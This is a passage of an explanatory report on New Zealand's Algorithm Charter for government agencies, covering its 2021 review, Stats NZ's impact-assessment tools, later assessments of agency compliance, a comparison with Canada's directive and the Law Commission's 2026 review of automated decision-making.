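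The matrix also resembles the first half of the Otago review process, in which an agency assesses its own proposal. In the second half, a regulator would have checked that assessment. Without this check, an agency may never find out that it has underestimated a risk.

### The researchers' reaction

When the charter was launched, Gavaghan told *The Guardian* that there was "plenty to like" in it and that it could be a blueprint for other governments, Global Government Forum reported. He was less sure how agencies would carry it out, and still said that a government-wide oversight body "seems like a good idea".

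Knott likewise called the charter "a very good model for other countries to consider", but noted that it was not binding and left departments to monitor themselves. He still wanted a separate agency, mainly to publish a register of the government's predictive systems and regular, standardised reports on how well they performed.

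## Has the charter worked?

The charter has prompted some agencies to list their algorithms, rate the risks and tell the public more, but agencies have been slow to take on the harder commitments. Nobody appears to have measured whether the charter has made decisions about people more accurate or fairer.

### What the Year 1 Review could show

Taylor Fry finished its review for Stats NZ in December 2021. In its report on data.govt.nz, the consultancy says it interviewed 25 agencies and subject experts. The appendix lists 14 agencies and ten experts, so the total seems to count the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment twice, once for Immigration New Zealand and once for its other units. The consultants chose to interview agencies that were likely to have high-risk algorithms. They sent questionnaires to others, including some that had not signed the charter, and read agencies' internal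 policies and similar frameworks from Australia, Britain and Canada.

Gavaghan was one of the ten experts. He was the only named expert from Otago, though one other expert asked not to be named. The consultants also read the Otago project's 2019 report as background. They did not say which expert made which comment, so readers cannot tell what Gavaghan contributed.

Under Stats NZ's terms of reference, the review did not cover changes to the charter's text, its voluntary nature, its extension to private companies, or any evaluation of outcomes or value for money. Stats NZ excluded outcomes because the charter was too new.

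The review is mainly evidence about what agencies did internally. The consultants asked officials what they had done and experts what they thought of it. They did not check a sample of decisions or compare error rates from before and after the charter's launch. An agency could list an algorithm, rate its risk and set up an ethics committee without the algorithm making any fewer mistakes.

### What agencies had done by the end of 2021

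Support for the charter was almost universal. Agencies liked having a common set of promises across government, and some data teams said it gave them standing to raise concerns with senior managers early on. One expert objected to its vague wording and lack of accountability.

Most of the practical work was listing algorithms and rating their risks. The Ministry of Justice had put a list of its operational algorithms online, with the purpose, users and risk rating of each. The police had commissioned and published a stocktake, then used it to write a policy on managing algorithms. Taylor Fry cited the police's work as a good example, but was not a neutral judge, because the police had hired it to do the stocktake.

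Some agencies had started asking software suppliers harder questions about bias and about how their models reached results. Others had chosen simpler, less accurate models over more complex ones to meet the commitment on human oversight. That may be a sensible trade, but it could also mean more wrong decisions, and a review that doesn't look at outcomes can't show which.

It was hard to know how much of the change in agencies' practices was due to the charter. Agencies were already following other policies on privacy and data ethics, and Taylor Fry said some changes might have happened anyway. The clearest effect was on publication. Most of the agencies that had put lists of algorithms online would not have done so without the charter.

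Officials were less careful when they summarised this for the Minister of Statistics, David Clark, in July 2022. The consultants had written that the charter at least partly influenced agencies' new risk policies, ethics committees and stocktakes, but officials listed these as things agencies had done "as a result of the Charter". The government later repeated the stronger wording in a public plan.

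### Where agencies struggled

Most agencies had not yet dealt with the more difficult commitments, such as finding and managing bias. Many lacked the expertise. There are several ways to measure bias, and reducing one kind may increase another. Agencies also had trouble finding experts in Māori data, who were few and often advised several agencies at once, sometimes unpaid.

The charter does not define an algorithm, so some agencies with hundreds of processes had to decide, one by one, whether it covered them. They were unsure about tools that inform policy or funding, tools that save staff time without directly affecting a decision, and business rules. Taylor Fry still thought a fixed definition would do more harm than good, because it might leave out something important, and recommended more examples instead.

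Officials had told Shaw in 2020 that the first-year review would check how self-assessment was working. The review found that most agencies considered the risk matrix too simple, and some had replaced it with their own tools. Some thought it was easy to game, since each agency rates itself. When agencies shared case studies, some thought that another agency had underrated the risk of a key algorithm.

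No signatory said that the charter was stifling innovation, and few found it a burden. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as the consultants noted, many agencies were only starting and most of the expense was still to come. The one sophisticated user that had declined to sign feared the cost, and may have been thinking of these later expenses.

### What Taylor Fry suggested

Although the charter's voluntary nature was out of scope, Taylor Fry made suggestions that would have put more pressure on agencies, including a public register of algorithms, updated every year, and an oversight body that could advise agencies and take complaints. Some experts also proposed non-binding audits, like those Archives New Zealand carries out on public record-keeping every five years.

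The consultants did not think more enforcement would necessarily hold back innovation. They argued that some might be needed to maintain public acceptance, without which agencies could not keep developing these tools.

They scored each suggestion out of five for importance and for ease, where five meant very important or very easy. The oversight body got four for importance and one for ease.

### What Stats NZ did next

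Stats NZ published the review around the end of July 2022, seven months after the date on it. Officials told Clark that they supported the findings and were working out how to phase in the recommendations. A member of the public then asked for the action plan. Stats NZ refused the request in its reply of 1 September, *Official Information Act request* (2022), saying that no such plan existed or that it could not find one.

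Stats NZ was also behind on its own compliance. It had drafted a questionnaire to find gaps in its use of algorithms and tried it on two internal cases. It then cancelled a workshop in August 2021 because of a Covid-19 lockdown, moved staff to other work, and had only recently resumed the compliance work. RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022) reported the missing plan and said the review had received little publicity.

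In December 2022, the government made a firmer promise through the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments commit to reforms and independent reviewers assess them. Stats NZ agreed to set up a network of signatories, plan how to carry out the review's main recommendations, and provide tools by the end of 2024. The reviewers rated the commitment's ambition as low and its early results as moderate, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*. That was a fair result by the standards of New Zealand's whole plan, since the Partnership's *New Zealand Results Report 2022–2024* (2025) found significant results for none of the plan's eight commitments.

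The Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024) records that the network, or "community of practice", started in 2023 and held its fourth meeting in April 2024. Stats NZ released the tools in December 2023, a year before its deadline.

### The algorithm impact assessment

The new tools are the most substantial change to the charter system since 2020. Stats NZ's *Algorithm impact assessment user guide* sets out a process that works as follows:

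1. While planning a new algorithm, an agency answers a short set of screening questions, the "threshold assessment". The main one is whether the algorithm is likely to automate or inform a decision with a "material impact" on people. That means a decision that could reasonably be expected to harm their rights, opportunities or access to important services.
2. If any answer is "yes" or "unsure", the agency completes a long questionnaire on matters such as data, bias, privacy, security and partnership with Māori.
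3. It writes a report on the risks and how it will control them.
4. Senior people in the agency decide whether to go ahead.

The threshold assessment replaces the risk matrix and settles some cases that the matrix left open, such as ACC's automatic claims system. Stats NZ says in the guide that decisions affecting access to ACC services are likely to have a material impact, so the system would almost certainly need a full assessment.

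The guide also explains that the risk a program poses depends on how it is used. A program that turns handwriting into text is harmless in an archive, but if an agency uses it to read application forms, it may misread some people's handwriting and damage their chances. The Otago researchers drew a similar lesson from the police screening form. Two of them, Knott and Liddicoat, gave Stats NZ feedback on the tools, and the agency thanks both in the guide. By then Knott had moved to Victoria University of Wellington.

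The main weakness of the matrix remains, because agencies still assess themselves and no outsider has to check the result. Agencies are also "free to adopt these documents" in whole or in part, and Stats NZ has not updated the charter itself to match them. In June 2026, the official page on data.govt.nz still included the instruction for signatories to use the risk matrix, and described Stats NZ as "now commencing work" on the findings of the 2021 review.

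### Which suggestions did the government carry out?

*Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI*, a white paper by Bocacao, Knott and Lensen (16 March 2026), is the most thorough check on progress. It draws on a master's thesis by Johniel Bocacao, who works at ACC. Bocacao sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups and judged that the government had completed two. Two more had advanced, mainly through others' efforts, and three showed no public sign of progress. The table combines these findings with Taylor Fry's scores.

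| Suggestion | Importance | Ease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community of practice | 5 | 4 | Started in 2023 |
| Clearer guidance on what the charter covers | 4 | 3 | Released in December 2023 |
| More detailed risk assessment | 3 | 3 | Released in December 2023 |
| Technical guide to bias and human oversight | 5 | 2 | Partial: agencies can use a Ministry of Social Development guide from 2021 |
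| Detailed guidance on partnership with Māori | 4 | 2 | Partial: Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori data organisation, wrote its own model for governing AI |
| Annual public register | 4 | 2 | Not created |
| Oversight body | 4 | 1 | Not created |
| Non-binding audits | 3 | 1 | No evidence of any |

Stats NZ carried out the suggestions that Taylor Fry considered fairly easy. The suggestions that would have let outsiders see or check what agencies were doing scored lowest for ease, and none of them has been carried out. Te Kāhui Raraunga has called for an urgent overhaul of the charter to match its model.

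### How well have individual agencies complied?

Evidence about individual agencies is patchy and comes mostly from their replies to information requests. In May 2024, nearly four years after signing, the Ministry for the Environment (2024) had no catalogue of its algorithms and had not named the public contact that the charter requires. The ministry said that none of the algorithms it had identified so far focused on individuals. But some produced models that councils use for zoning, which can significantly affect landowners.

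The New Zealand Defence Force (2024) said the same month that it was at an early stage, having adopted a new approach to analytics in 2023. The Public Service Commission uses no algorithms and signed for consistency across government, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how much the charter governs.

In December 2025, Bocacao searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found only one agency-wide stocktake that an agency had reported itself, from the Ministry of Justice. The search may have missed documents with other titles, and it evidently did not count the stocktake that the police bought from Taylor Fry. Bocacao and colleagues also had a stronger finding. Two years after Stats NZ released the impact assessment, they could not find a completed one from any agency. Some agencies may have completed assessments privately, but the public can't learn from those.

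### The charter beside the newer AI policies

Since 2024, the government has given most of its attention to AI. The Government Chief Digital Officer is responsible for AI in the public service, while the Chief Data Steward still looks after the charter.

The government released a Public Service AI Framework in 2025. ITP's *Govt's plan on a page for public sector AI* described it as a single slide with little supporting detail. The framework is now part of a national AI strategy that the government launched in July 2025, according to the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. Neither replaces the charter, but agencies now have two overlapping sets of guidance, and some rely mainly on the newer one. Inland Revenue, for example, says its AI governance follows the Chief Digital Officer's guidance, and deals with the charter as part of its general data management programme.

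The newer work may produce something like a register. Bocacao and colleagues say that the Chief Digital Officer has committed to a central AI register by 2027. The commitment looks narrower in the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*, which describes a hub where agencies can share registries, standards and tools with one another but includes no promise of public access. A register of AI might also leave out older statistical tools such as RoC*RoI, even though they can affect someone's liberty.

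Meanwhile, the use of AI is growing quickly. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 uses in 59 organisations in 2026, up from 272 in 70 organisations in the previous survey. In 2026, 167 of the uses were in operation. Generative AI, which produces text or images, was the most common kind. Most uses were meant to help staff with their own work, and more than half also supported public services, directly or indirectly.

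### The comparison with Canada

In Bocacao's view, only Canada had anything comparable when the charter came out. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers fewer principles, but its instructions to agencies are more exact.

| Topic | New Zealand's charter | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Required | Required, with a description of what is sufficient |
| Human oversight | Required | Depends on impact; low-impact systems may not need a person directly involved |
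| Peer review | Required regularly | Depends on impact, which also decides how expert the reviewers must be |
| Impact assessments | Voluntary; none found in public | Agencies must publish them |
| Affected communities | Agencies must engage with them | Only if an impact assessment shows a need |
| Indigenous perspective | Required | Not required |

The commitments in New Zealand's charter apply in full only to high-risk algorithms. Canada has reviewed its directive four times, including twice since ChatGPT appeared. Canada does better in the comparison on instructions and upkeep, while New Zealand does better on the values agencies are meant to consider. Bocacao and colleagues compared the rules, not their results, so the comparison doesn't show that Canadian decisions are better.

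They think existing law is strong enough for government AI but the guidance is too scattered, so they do not conclude that New Zealand needs a new law. Their main example is the Official Information Act, which lets people ask for the reasons behind a decision that affects them. The agency must give the facts it relied on, their sources, and the reasoning that connects them to the result. An approximate explanation made up afterwards is not enough. On this view, an agency that lets an unexplainable system make such a decision is already breaking the law.

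A recent court case gives this some support. In *Yorston v Attorney-General*, the Ministry of Justice's automated system had made errors in a report of someone's criminal convictions. According to *Automation under review* (2026), by the law firm Simpson Grierson, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that judges could not review errors made by a machine, and held the ministry responsible. The appeal failed because the issues no longer had any practical effect.

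A right to reasons still has the limits of individual rights that Knott and his Otago colleagues described in 2019. To address some of these limits, the white paper proposes a public register on data.govt.nz, which already hosts government datasets. Each entry would include at least the algorithm's purpose, the answers to the threshold questions and, for more serious algorithms, the latest peer review. The register would help people find out which algorithms affect them, but entries might not include error rates, which are not part of the required minimum.

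### The case for a light touch

Ministers' reasons for a light-touch approach have shifted somewhat since 2020, when officials worried about compliance costs and deterring signatories, and the emphasis is now on productivity. The Government Chief Digital Officer says Cabinet wants agencies to adopt AI for its benefits while managing the risks. Judith Collins, the Minister for Digitising Government, said in a 2025 statement on Scoop that AI could cut waiting times and free staff for frontline work, but the government "must ensure it is done right".

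Most of the government's AI uses are administrative, and a heavy process for every one of them would waste time. But the critics are mostly asking for disclosure and for checks on the serious cases, which would take much less time. Even the Institute of Directors' *The next phase of public sector AI* urges larger public bodies to consider publishing registers by the end of 2026 that show each system's owner, risk level and assurance status.

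### The Law Commission's review

The strongest official sign of dissatisfaction came on 21 April 2026, when the Law Commission (2026), an independent body that recommends changes to the law, announced that the Minister of Justice had asked it to review automated decision-making by government. The commission said that New Zealand had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies should use such systems lawfully and consistently. The announcement did not mention the charter, which had been in force for almost six years.

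The commission's president, Mark Hickford, said that agencies were handling legal risks on their own, which could lead to poor practice and legal liability, but also to "unnecessary risk aversion" that discourages innovation. If Hickford is right, the lack of clear rules has been causing some of the harm that officials hoped to avoid by keeping the charter light.

The review covers systems that only advise a human and systems that decide alone, from simple rules to AI agents. The Law Commission will consider whether agencies need explicit legal authority to automate decisions, whether a dedicated legal framework is desirable, what further safeguards are needed, and whether Māori interests require specific measures. It will not consider the regulation of AI in general. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report by mid-2028. The government will then decide whether to act on its recommendations.
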